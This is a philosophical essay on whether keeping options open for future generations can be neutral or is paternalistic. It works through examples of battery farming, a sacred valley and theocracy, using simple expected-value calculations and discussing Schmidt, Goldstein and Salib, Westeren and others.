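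Morris dancing is on the essay's list as a joke, but Morris dancers might ask who decides what goes on it. Tuberculosis is an easy case because hardly anyone's way of life depends on it. Battery farming is harder, since many people make a living from it and many more buy the eggs. The essay adds that people once considered many atrocities acceptable. This is a reason to fear what later people may do with their options, but also a reason to doubt today's list, which will omit whatever people today wrongly accept. The writer finds no way to avoid both endless reflection and "temporal colonisation".

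### An older problem about freedom

If liberty as such is valuable, it is hard to explain why religious freedom should matter more than the freedom to be cruel to animals. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, calls this the problem of discrimination, meaning the difficulty of telling important freedoms from unimportant ones. Joseph Raz discussed a similar problem earlier in *The Morality of Freedom*.

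Raz answered that freedom matters because it lets people be part authors of their own lives, which is valuable only when they pursue something good. People who can't be cruel to animals therefore lose nothing important. This solves the problem, but a defender of neutrality can't use it because it relies on a view of what is good. Raz was a perfectionist, so he had no need to be neutral about that.

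In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall doubts that immoral options are always worthless to the people who have them. He uses Bernard Williams's version of Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is wrong, but without that option Gauguin could not live on his own terms. Wall therefore distinguishes an interest in an option from a claim to it. People have a claim only if their interest is weighty enough to impose duties on others, and nobody has a claim to treat others wrongly.

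A defender of openness can admit that banning battery farming would take something important from a family that has kept hens in cages for three generations, and still say that the family has an interest in continuing but no claim to do so. But whether the family has a claim depends partly on whether caging hens wrongs the hens, which is the question she hoped to leave to later people.

The same difficulty arises in debates about children. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have "rights-in-trust", which adults must save for them until they grow up. In a passage quoted in Millum's *Foundation of Child's Right to Open Future* (2014), Feinberg says a child has a right to have his "future options kept open" until he can decide among them. Defenders of openness seem to want much the same for future generations. But *The ethics of Wegovy*, a paper on giving children a weight-loss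 drug, reports Millum's objection that morally abhorrent options do not make anyone more autonomous. For example, a boy whose mother never taught him to run dogfights has one fewer option but little reason to complain.

Millum later argued in *No right to an open future* that there is no compelling case for a distinctive right of this kind, and that claims made in its name, when justified, rest on the child's interests or on other rights. If the same is true of generations, we owe later people schools and clean water because these are good for them or they have a right to them. Slave plantations would then cause no difficulty, but the defender would have given up the idea that keeping options open is itself what we owe.

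### Keeping the list short

A defender might ban only those options that destroy other people's options. This rule seems to rely only on the value of openness. A slaveholder gains one option, while the people he enslaves lose nearly all of theirs. In a passage that Wall quotes, Mill similarly says that people should be free to pursue their own good as long as they don't try to deprive others of theirs.

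Even among humans, the rule doesn't fully capture what is wrong with torture. If a guard tortures a prisoner for an hour and she recovers completely, she has lost about as many options as she would in a traffic jam. Torture is terrible mostly because of the pain. The rule also covers too much, because clearing the forest destroys the option of living beside it. To ban the plantation but allow the city, someone has to decide how large or how unjust a loss must be before the rule applies.

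Factory farming is a harder test, because the animals it harms are not the ones choosing it. If only people's options count, it is acceptable apart from the smell and the risk of disease. Counting hens' options as well makes it unacceptable, since a hen in a battery cage can't spread her wings. But the same reasoning also counts against herding, because the herder fences in his sheep and eventually kills them, which leaves them no options at all.

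Even if we counted hens' options, we would still miss much of what critics of factory farming object to. Suppose breeders produced a hen that was in pain all her life but never wanted to leave her cage. The cage would not keep her from anything she would choose, but many critics would consider this worse than current practice.

Another possibility is to permanently ban only what all reasonable views condemn. Liberals often limit neutrality to reasonable values anyway, and slavery and torture now seem to qualify for such a ban, though they came to qualify late. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, notes that MacAskill's key example of someone who brought about moral progress is Benjamin Lay, who inspired Quakers to oppose slavery. When Lay attacked slave-keepers in the 1730s, many respectable Quakers owned slaves, so a rule that required agreement would not have banned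 slavery. A permanent ban is much less useful once everyone reasonable already condemns the practice.

Factory farming would not make this list today because thoughtful people disagree about how much animals matter. The defender could add it by calling everyone who accepts it unreasonable. She might be right, but she would be relying on her own view of animals, and the herder could reasonably ask whether she would add his way of life next.

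Schliesser also quotes the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks our basic interest is in not being forced to embrace, or become implicated in, ends we find repugnant, rather than in choosing our ends. This makes it harder for opponents of factory farming to accept keeping options open as a compromise. If their generation deliberately passes on the sheds, the breeds and the legal permission, they may feel implicated in whatever follows. A farmer who believes that animals exist for human use may feel just as implicated in a ban that binds his grandchildren.

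Schliesser objects that MacAskill wants to preserve a plurality of values but also wants the future's values to be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". Accepting deep moral disagreement would mean tolerating some views that are close-minded and averse to moral risk. People who hold such views may suspect that "reasonable" just means open-minded, and Schliesser expects them to resist.

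### Bans that later people can lift

Perhaps the bans don't have to be permanent. A generation could outlaw battery farming but let later people repeal the law if, say, two thirds of voters agree twice, 20 years apart. Many countries treat slavery roughly this way. Americans could pass a constitutional amendment to repeal the one that abolished slavery, but hardly anyone wants to.

A revisable ban is not neutral, because it makes one option harder to take up than its rivals. But it avoids lock-in if repeal isn't too difficult, and people can support it without being certain they are right. If the ban turns out to be a mistake, people go without cheap eggs until they repeal it.

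If the repeal is the mistake, however, people can restore the ban but can't undo what has happened to the hens. Suppose that a generation that inherits the ban has a 5 percent chance of repealing it, and a generation that inherits no ban has a 45 percent chance of restoring it. In the long run, the share of generations that allow the sheds is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1.

This might satisfy someone who wants each generation to be able to decide. But if the valley's sheds use a million hens a year, each 30-year generation that allows them adds 30 million hens to the total.

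It also matters who can lift the ban. The law could require the consent of the people who would be enslaved before a ban on slavery is lifted, which would make repeal very unlikely but still possible. Hens can't consent, so a human would have to speak for them, and farmers and their opponents would choose different people to do it. Whether a revisable ban on factory farming lasts therefore depends on whether later voters care about the animals.

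### When the deciders have bad values

In *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, Oswald-Drummond (2023) argues that we can't count on later people to care. He is answering the claim that humanity should keep going because it can always choose extinction later. He replies that people in the worst futures would probably be unable or unwilling to reflect and coordinate well enough to make that decision, since a world whose people could and would do so would hardly be so bad.

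The same reasoning applies to options such as the sheds. Letting later people decide protects the hens mainly when those people are kind and careful. Such people probably won't build the sheds, or will close them on learning how much the hens suffer, so a ban would have made little difference. Evidence of that suffering won't change the minds of people who are cruel or indifferent.

Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, separates two things that later people need, the ability to change course and the motivation to do so. For the sheds, the possibilities are:

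| | Want to close the sheds | Don't want to |
|---|---|---|
| Able to close them | Sheds close | Sheds stay |
| Unable to close them | Sheds stay | Sheds stay |

Good intentions may not be enough, for instance if a country closes its sheds but imports the same kind of eggs from its neighbors. On a larger scale, Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Oswald-Drummond quotes, says that if people settle distant stars before they have reflected together, the distances could make it much harder for them to coordinate on any moral priority. Rozendal accepts that some option value remains, because wise and capable people might still occasionally be heading for a bad future.

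How much all this matters depends on how heavily harm counts. Suppose that closing an option forever scores 0. If it stays open, there is a 70 percent chance that later people will use it well, which scores +1, and a 30 percent chance that they will use it badly, which scores −1. Openness is then worth

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = +0.4.

For someone who counts harm ten times as much, it is worth

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3.

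She would close the option, and leave it open only if the chance of good use were above 10/11 (about 91 percent). She and her neighbor can disagree about whether to keep the option open even if they agree about everything that later people might do with it.

The usual argument for waiting assumes that people will act on what they learn. Suppose that some of the people who would have used the option badly learn about the harm and give it up, which scores 0. If r is the chance that they do, openness is worth

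0.7 − 3(1 − r) = 3r − 2.3.

Someone who counts harm ten times as much would now keep the option open if r were more than about three quarters. But if Oswald-Drummond is right, r is likely to be low, because people who would misuse the option are less likely to look for such evidence or care about it.

Some moral views give suffering even more weight. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) describes views on which nothing has positive value in itself, and the less there is of what is bad, the better. Such views often have roots in Buddhist or Epicurean philosophy. People who hold them can still value a hospital because it relieves suffering, but they must reject Carter's non-specific value of freedom if he means that options are good in themselves. If using an option well would only add pleasure, without reducing anything bad, the +1 in the example becomes 0, and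 openness is then worse than closure however small the chance of misuse.

### Replies on behalf of openness

A commenter on Oswald-Drummond's post objected that the title could lead readers to think that trying to preserve options doesn't work in general, when the argument is about extinction. Other options do need separate treatment. Free speech, the power to repeal laws and better knowledge of what hens feel can help reformers even in a society that treats hens badly. Lay changed people's minds while living among slaveholders. The example with a 70 percent chance of good use leaves out reformers like him because it treats each possible society as if it had only one set of values.

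A defender could therefore keep open the options that help people stop harm and close some of those that help them inflict it. That seems sensible, but it again requires a list. Oswald-Drummond also points out, in reply to a different comment, that preventing a bad lock-in is not always good, since the lock-in might have prevented something worse.

Lukas Gloor, whom Oswald-Drummond quotes at length, also thinks people often exaggerate the argument from option value, but he gives three reasons to take it seriously. First, some risk of terrible outcomes would remain after a long reflection, and people would need to be able to reduce it. Second, people will know more by then and may find that failing to act causes more suffering than they had thought. Third, if many people then conclude that creating good things matters more than suffering-focused views allow, the future may turn out better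 by that standard than it now appears.

The first two reasons apply even to someone who cares only about suffering. For example, later people might discover that wild birds suffer more than caged ones. If their ancestors had permanently forbidden all interference with the forest, they couldn't help the wild birds.

Another, more pessimistic commenter on the post thinks that even reflective futures under human control could be terrible. People might accept enormous suffering for enormous benefits, endorse harsh retribution, or care more about free will than about preventing harm. Long reflection doesn't reassure the commenter, because it might leave the goal itself unquestioned, as when machines that aim to fill the universe with paperclips first reflect at length on whether to make them green or blue. An inquiry in the valley could similarly deliberate for a century and recommend only slightly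 wider cages.

But anyone who distrusts later people this much should also worry about who will write the permanent laws. Suppose the person who counts harm ten times as much can either leave the question of battery farming open, at −2.3, or start a contest to settle it forever. If she wins, the ban scores 0. If she loses, her opponents put a right to cage hens into the constitution, people use it, and the result scores −10. By her values, the contest is better than openness only if her chance of winning is above 77 percent. In a country where most voters buy eggs from caged hens, her chance is probably much lower.

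MacAskill sees a similar advantage in ruling out lock-in for everyone. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, he argues that if people know nobody will be able to lock in their values, they are under less pressure to lock in their own first. Opponents of factory farming could accept such an agreement without trusting later people to be kind, but the hens would bear part of the risk.

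## Defending open options without claiming neutrality

Every attempt to decide which options to close relied on somebody's view about hens or about who is reasonable. A defender of openness can admit that her policy suits some conceptions of the good better than others and argue that it is right anyway, much as a town can ban coal fires without claiming that the ban suits people who love them. But then she has to say what she favors and why people who don't share her values should have to live with the result.

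Schmidt favors freedom, Goldstein and Salib favor markets and democracy, and Westeren favors autonomy. Goldstein and Salib call their view "long-term liberalism", and Schmidt uses the same name but means something different by it.

### Freedom as a response to uncertainty

Schmidt thinks that freedom should be a central goal of institutions, public policy and social norms, and that people should often give special weight to freedom in the distant future. On the account he prefers, you are free to do something only if you are able to do it, so nobody in the drained valley is free to herd, even if no law forbids it.

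Schmidt follows Carter in giving freedom non-specific value. Carter compares freedom to money, which you want both for particular things, such as a bar of chocolate, and for whatever you turn out to want later. Schmidt adds that people change more than they expect to, that they benefit from exploring before they commit to a career or a partner, and that they learn from the ways of life their neighbors try out. This last benefit grows with time. The people who try an experiment in living may sacrifice a good deal, but if it works, every later generation can copy it.

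A monk may accept that people change and think this is why he needs a vow. Schmidt also assumes that better options add more to a person's freedom, so somebody has to judge which options are better. But his argument requires only that people with many different ethical views have reason to value freedom, so it doesn't need neutrality.

He then argues that longtermists in particular should be liberals, because they can't predict much about the far future and they disagree about what would make it good. Schmidt therefore recommends robust actions, which turn out well, or at least not very badly, whichever facts and moral views are correct. He also prefers actions that later people can reverse, and actions that increase what later people know and can do. Schmidt and Barrett similarly suggest making institutions better at improving themselves instead of drawing up a blueprint for the distant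 future. Schmidt thinks protecting freedom usually helps with all of this. He also proposes a "temporal subsidiarity principle", under which people leave decisions to those who live closest in time to the problem, as a country might leave local matters to local councils.

Schmidt's example of an action that isn't robust is setting up a fundamentalist Christian theocracy. He grants a small chance that theocracy is the best political system. But many credible moral views condemn it far more strongly than they condemn liberal democracy, so it is the riskier choice.

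Some invented numbers make it easier to see how this argument works. Suppose that a founding generation can either keep options open or set up a theocracy, and that it takes three moral views seriously, which score the two choices as follows:

| | Liberal view | Traditional view | Theocratic view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Theocracy | 0 | 50 | 100 |

One founder gives the liberal view a 60 percent chance of being correct, the traditional view 30 percent and the theocratic view 10 percent. For her, the choices are worth

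openness: 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 58

theocracy: 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 25.

Another founder gives the same three views 20, 30 and 50 percent. For him, they are worth

openness: 0.2 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 30

theocracy: 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 65.

The second founder thinks there is an even chance that the theocratic view is wrong, so he is less sure of his favorite view than the first founder is of hers. Yet the same method leads him to set up a theocracy. Moral uncertainty therefore favors openness only for people who already find liberal views fairly likely. If a founder gives the traditional view a 30 percent chance of being right, the method favors openness only if she gives the liberal view more than about 41 percent.

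So it matters whose uncertainty counts. If each society relies on its own, a mostly liberal one will keep its options open and a mostly devout one won't, and both can say they took moral uncertainty seriously. Averaging the two founders' probabilities gives a near tie, with openness at 44 and theocracy at 45. The founders could try to use the probabilities later people will assign, but those depend partly on what the founders do, since people who grow up in a theocracy will probably find the theocratic view more likely.

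Schmidt could answer that these probabilities should depend on the evidence and arguments, and he may think that these support the liberal view much better than the theocratic one. He may be right, but then his case depends mostly on the arguments for liberalism. The second founder needs to hear those arguments, because telling him to be less certain won't change his decision.

The method also requires a common scale for different moral views. A theocrat might say that 100 is far too low because people's souls are at stake. If we multiply both of the theocratic view's scores by 10, even the first founder should choose theocracy, by 115 to 67. To prevent people from winning by raising the stakes, we could give every view 100 points for the choice it prefers and 0 for the other. But this ignores how strongly each view favors its choice. Someone who gives the three views 45, 45 and 10 percent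 should choose openness on the original scores, by 50.5 to 32.5, and theocracy on the equalized ones, by 55 to 45. Her beliefs haven't changed, but the equalized scores count the traditional view's mild preference for theocracy as much as the liberal view's strong objection.

Schmidt mentions the formal methods philosophers have developed for decisions of this kind, but he relies on broad rules of thumb. He treats the preference for freedom as a default that can be overridden on particular issues. For example, he says the moral risk of allowing factory farming may far outweigh any reason to allow it.

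Reversibility is a better reason for the second founder to reconsider. The scores so far treat both choices as final, but people in an open society could later set up a theocracy if they became convinced it was right, while people in a theocracy might not be able to leave it. Suppose that, on the theocratic view, a late theocracy is as good as an early one. The second founder should then choose openness if he thinks that, if the theocratic view is correct, an open society would have more than a 78 percent chance of adopting theocracy. He may well doubt that the chance is so high, and he may also care about the people who die outside the faith in the meantime.

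Schmidt also argues against restricting freedom now in order to have more of it later. Institutions tend to last, and elites use their power to keep it, so repression today makes repression tomorrow more likely. He points out that promises of a few years of dictatorship followed by a free communist society have not turned out well. This gives longtermists a reason to distrust anyone who promises that repression now will bring greater freedom later. It doesn't rule out every restriction, and Schmidt accepts limits on emissions for the sake of later people's freedom.

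### The case for markets and democracy

Goldstein and Salib leave open which future would be best and ask which institutions are most likely to lead to a good one. They check whether the standard arguments for markets and democracy would still hold in a future with very powerful AI, explosive economic growth and settlements in space, and they think most would. They compare longtermists who expect disaster to Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but didn't foresee how liberal societies would respond, for example by building welfare states.

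Goldstein and Salib begin their argument for markets with knowledge that people can't easily put into words. A herder may be unable to say how much she values a wet meadow, but she reveals something about it when she chooses between meadows at different prices. A planner with an enormous computer could process such information faster, but would still have to get it from people. Goldstein and Salib also argue that markets encourage invention, and that easier bargaining could help people deal with harms such as pollution.

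One of Goldstein and Salib's arguments for democracy is that leaders who need many people's support to stay in power have more reason to spend on things that benefit everyone. Suppose a leader has 100 units to spend in a country of 1,000 people. If he needs the support of only 10 generals, he can give each of them 10. If he needs 500 voters, the same money comes to 0.2 each, so he would do better to build a road worth 1 to everybody. Voters can also remove bad rulers peacefully, and they can do this without knowing which policy is best, as long as they notice that things are going badly. Goldstein and Salib expect peaceful removal to matter more in the future, when dictators might live much longer. They concede that another standard argument, that large electorates pool what voters know, may become weaker as technology improves everyone's predictions.

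None of this requires them to say whether the valley should become a city or stay a forest. But buyers today may close options that later people would want because, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, prices mostly reflect the preferences of people now alive. They suggest that people who expect to live for thousands of years will take more interest in the distant future. Such people would still have more reason to protect what they themselves want than what the unborn might want, so a forest that none of them cared about could be lost.

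Goldstein and Salib also criticize the formal definition of viatopia, under which a society must have at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. In their example, a small group of people with good morals could seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely. The plan has a 20 percent chance of success, and success would bring society to 50 percent of the physically possible maximum. Keeping markets and democracy is certain to bring it to 45 percent. If failure is worth nothing, the expected values are

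seizing power: 0.2 × 50 = 10

markets and democracy: 1 × 45 = 45.

Only the first plan has any chance of reaching the threshold, although it is much worse on average. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which plan viatopians should choose, or whether the answer would change if the liberal plan were certain to reach only 15 percent. They themselves would choose the liberal plan either way, because they care about expected value, not passing a threshold.

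MacAskill can probably answer this objection. He defines which societies are viatopias without recommending whatever makes reaching one most likely. He also compares societies with the best feasible outcome, which may be well below what is physically possible. If it is 80 percent of the physical maximum, a society at 45 percent of that maximum has about 56 percent of the feasible best and therefore qualifies. MacAskill may also want much the same institutions as Goldstein and Salib. His list of conditions, published by Forethought, includes decision-making that helps people realize what they value, and Goldstein and Salib allow that their own view may be one version of viatopia. Their example is still a good reason not to treat the threshold as a target.

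However, the example also shows how much Goldstein and Salib's liberalism depends on results. If markets and democracy were certain to reach only 8 percent, seizing power would be better by their standard. They would presumably doubt that the figures could ever look like this. Someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves would oppose the group whatever the figures were.

All these percentages require a measure of value. For markets, Goldstein and Salib rely mostly on the satisfaction of preferences. In the economic theorems they use, people are better off when they get more of what they would choose. This seems fair to both the herder and the planner, since it counts what each wants. Rich people's preferences have more influence on prices, but Goldstein and Salib would correct for this with taxes and transfers. Measuring value by preferences is less fair to the woman who holds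 the valley sacred. In her view the valley would be holy even if nobody wanted it to be, so a payment that left her preferences as well satisfied as before would not address her objection.

Satisfying people's preferences doesn't require keeping options open, either. Goldstein and Salib argue that the future may be very good even if values are locked in, because selfish people whose values never change can still trade and vote. They admit that lock-in is more worrying if welfare consists of objective goods such as art or friendship, since markets might then keep efficiently supplying people with things that do them little good. They are therefore defending particular institutions, which often leave options open, rather than openness itself.

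### Holding later people's autonomy in trust

Westeren objects to a similar standard, under which a generation should maximize what people are willing to pay for. If only satisfying preferences matters, the cheapest policy may be to leave later people an artificial river and raise them to enjoy gondola rides on it. He thinks this would violate their autonomy, which he describes, following Raz, as the ability to be part author of one's own life.

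On his account, one generation can violate the autonomy of another in two ways. It can interfere with how later people form their conceptions of the good, as with the gondolas, or it can leave them without the options they need to live by those conceptions. Besides food and water, later people therefore need enough options to make meaningful choices, and enough variety to suit people with very different aims. The present generation should not try to determine what they will value, and when it chooses what to preserve, it should steer their values toward its own as little as possible.

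A generation can't entirely avoid influencing what its successors value. If it leaves only a forest, many of them will probably come to love forests. If it leaves a forest, pasture and land for building, it still influences them, but in what direction is much harder to say. O'Neill would reply that people who preserve an ancient wood do so because they value it, not to give their successors the choice of pulping it. Westeren answers that a generation can have good reason to pass on things it doesn't value itself, because later people need a range of options to live autonomous lives.

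Westeren reaches his own principle by rejecting two others. The philosopher David Wiggins proposed that people should never risk what is necessary to human life to gain luxuries. Westeren objects that this could leave people like the man in one of Raz's examples, who has fallen into a pit where he has enough to eat but can choose only things like when to sleep and when to scratch his ear. A second rule, modeled on Rawls, would make the worst-off generation as autonomous as possible. But some distant generation may face a terrible disaster, and all the earlier ones might have to live like the man in the pit to store up supplies for it.

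The Trusteeship Principle keeps this second rule but doesn't require the present generation to accept excessive losses of its own autonomy. That generation, as trustee of later people's rights, decides what counts as excessive. A trustee preserves other people's rights and doesn't exercise them for them, so Westeren also wants people to put off irreversible commitments.

A great deal depends on the limit. Suppose that a disaster is going to strike a later generation, and that people need an autonomy score of at least 5 to live autonomous lives:

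| | Present generation | Later generation |
|---|---|---|
| Save nothing | 10 | 1 |
| Save something | 7 | 2 |
| Save nearly everything | 3 | 3 |

Without a limit on the loss it must bear, the present generation would have to save nearly everything, and nobody would live an autonomous life. But the present generation sets this limit itself, and it benefits from setting it low. It will save something if it sets the limit at a loss of 3, but nothing if it sets the limit at 2.

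Westeren is aware of the danger and wants people to deliberate about the limit with later generations in mind. He mentions the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, who can advise the Welsh government and hold public bodies to account, but thinks that such representatives would almost certainly need more than advisory powers. He also argues that a generation can't successfully sacrifice its immediate successors for the sake of a distant generation, because the successors will set their own limit. This is a good answer but an incomplete one. It doesn't protect the successors from a generation that sets its own limit too low, since they can't recover what that generation has used up.

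It is also not obvious that the principle directs later people's values as little as possible. Westeren thinks it does, because it doesn't refer to anyone's subjective valuations. But somebody still has to judge which set of options gives people more autonomy, and the herder and the planner would judge differently. Westeren doesn't claim that the present generation can stay out of such matters. He thinks people may build a society that is just by their own standards, even though this will shape what their descendants value, but that they should then leave their descendants the means to reverse what they did, such as robust democratic institutions and a society in which unpopular ways of life survive.

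### From partiality to paternalism

Since each of these defenses favors something, critics may say that openness is paternalistic after all. Their argument might go like this:

1. Keeping options open favors some conceptions of the good over others.
2. People who adopt the policy are therefore acting on a view about what is good for later people.
3. Acting on such a view, in a matter that later people should decide, is paternalistic.
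4. So keeping options open is paternalistic.

The second step doesn't follow from the first. A mother whose adult son asks her which job to take might refuse to tell him because it is his life, or because she thinks struggling with the decision will improve his character. Either way, her refusal is better suited to a son who likes making his own decisions than to one who doesn't. But she is acting on a view about what is good for him only if her reason is to improve his character.

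Schmidt makes a related distinction between two reasons to care about freedom: it makes lives and societies go better, and people deserve respect as beings who set their own ends. For the second reason he draws on Maria Paola Ferretti, who argued in 2023 that respect for persons, including future ones, requires guaranteeing everyone a certain measure of freedom. Westeren reports that she also thinks people alive today would have to give up some of their own freedom to provide it. A generation that does so for her reason is giving future people what it owes them, and needn't believe that the freedom will benefit them.

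A generation that keeps options open because choosing makes people happier is closer to paternalism. But even this generation is paternalistic only if it also decides something that its successors should decide. Leaving the valley under ordinary law decides very little, because the successors can clear the forest or keep it. The third step is more plausible when the present generation makes openness permanent. Schmidt notes that Germany's constitution protects personal freedom with an "eternity clause", which prevents later amendments from removing that protection.

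Such clauses resemble Bengtson's example of constitutional policies adopted out of distrust of future people's choices. However, a generation can instead adopt one to stop later majorities from taking away other people's freedom. This isn't paternalistic, because it protects some future people from others. But if the aim is to stop an entire people from giving up freedoms they would later miss, the generation is protecting them from their own choices.

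Bengtson excludes cases where later people's preferences are very uncertain. This also helps the defender, because Schmidt's argument from uncertainty and Westeren's refusal to predict what people will value both apply to those cases. The defense is weaker when people know what their successors will want. Suppose only the shrine keepers' descendants will ever live in the valley, and everyone can see that they will want a settled duty and no choice about it. If the present generation keeps the alternatives open because it thinks choosing would be good for these descendants, it will find it much harder to deny being paternalistic.

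### Whose decision it is

A defender who relies on respect needs to explain which decisions belong to whom, a question some philosophers discuss as the sovereignty of generations. Gosseries (2016), in *Generational Sovereignty*, distinguishes effective sovereignty, which is roughly what a generation is able to bring about, from jurisdictional sovereignty, which is roughly what it has the authority to decide. Clearing the forest reduces what successors can do with the valley but leaves their authority over it intact. A law that forbids building forever takes away their authority to build, though they would still be able to.

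This distinction explains why it is difficult to protect later generations by law. According to *Constitutions and Future Generations*, constitutional guarantees can protect future generations from earlier ones, but the more people rely on rigid constitutions, the more they threaten the sovereignty of those future generations. Gosseries thinks that most, if not all, of the seventeen proposals for protecting future generations in the book where his chapter appeared would probably distribute effective sovereignty more fairly while restricting jurisdictional sovereignty only to a limited extent. In the valley, a rule that made people wait ten years before clearing the forest might have the same effect. It would slightly limit what each generation could decide, but make it more likely that the next generation still has a forest to make decisions about.

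But people also disagree about who the sovereign is. The philosopher Alessandro Ferrara (2023) treats a people as extending across generations, so those now alive must answer to past and future members when they change the constitution. He fears that a living generation free to remake everything might curtail the freedom of later ones. In *Sovereignty across living generations*, Gosseries (2025) defends the rival view, which looks at the constitution's legitimacy for each generation in turn.

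The shrine keepers might find Ferrara's picture closer to their own, since they think they owe something to twelve generations of ancestors. A defender who says that the valley's future belongs to whoever is alive at the time has therefore taken a side on what a people is. Her view isn't paternalistic, because she makes no claim about what is good for anyone, but many people still reject it.

### Imposing autonomy on people who don't want it

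The critic can make the complaint without the word "paternalism". Later people may not care about deciding for themselves how to live. They may want to live as their god or their ancestors require, and a generation that arranges the world so that they have to choose has imposed its own ideal on them, whatever its motives.

The usual answer is that options are easier to give up than to recover. People who inherit both an old forest and the land for a city can clear the forest if they don't want it, but people who inherit only the city can't restore the forest. So if the present generation is unsure what its successors will want, it does less harm by leaving too many options than by leaving too few.

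This is often true, but having to give up an option can itself be harmful, as it was for the shrine keepers when a buyer could make them an offer. Suppose that people who want a settled way of life lose 2 by having to settle it for themselves, while people who want a choice lose 10 by not having one. Leaving the options open then does less harm on average if the chance that the successors will want a choice is more than one in six. If the first group also loses 10, because it values the matter never having been up for decision, the chance has to be more than one in two.

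There are also options that people can't give up once they have them. If a generation learns how to engineer a deadly virus and publishes the method, its successors can forbid people to use it but can't easily unlearn it. The defender's answer is therefore much weaker for weapons than for forests, because with knowledge of this kind, leaving too many options is the mistake that nobody can correct.

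Finally, the answer assumes that later people are allowed to give their options up. Each of the shrine keepers' descendants can decline every offer and teach her children to do the same. But if she wants to bind her own descendants to that choice, the defender has to stop her, because they would lose an option they couldn't recover. The keepers can have a law that protects the shrine, but only if later people may repeal it. The defender can truthfully tell them that this restriction isn't meant for their own good and that the decision belongs to their descendants, but the keepers think the decision was made twelve generations ago.
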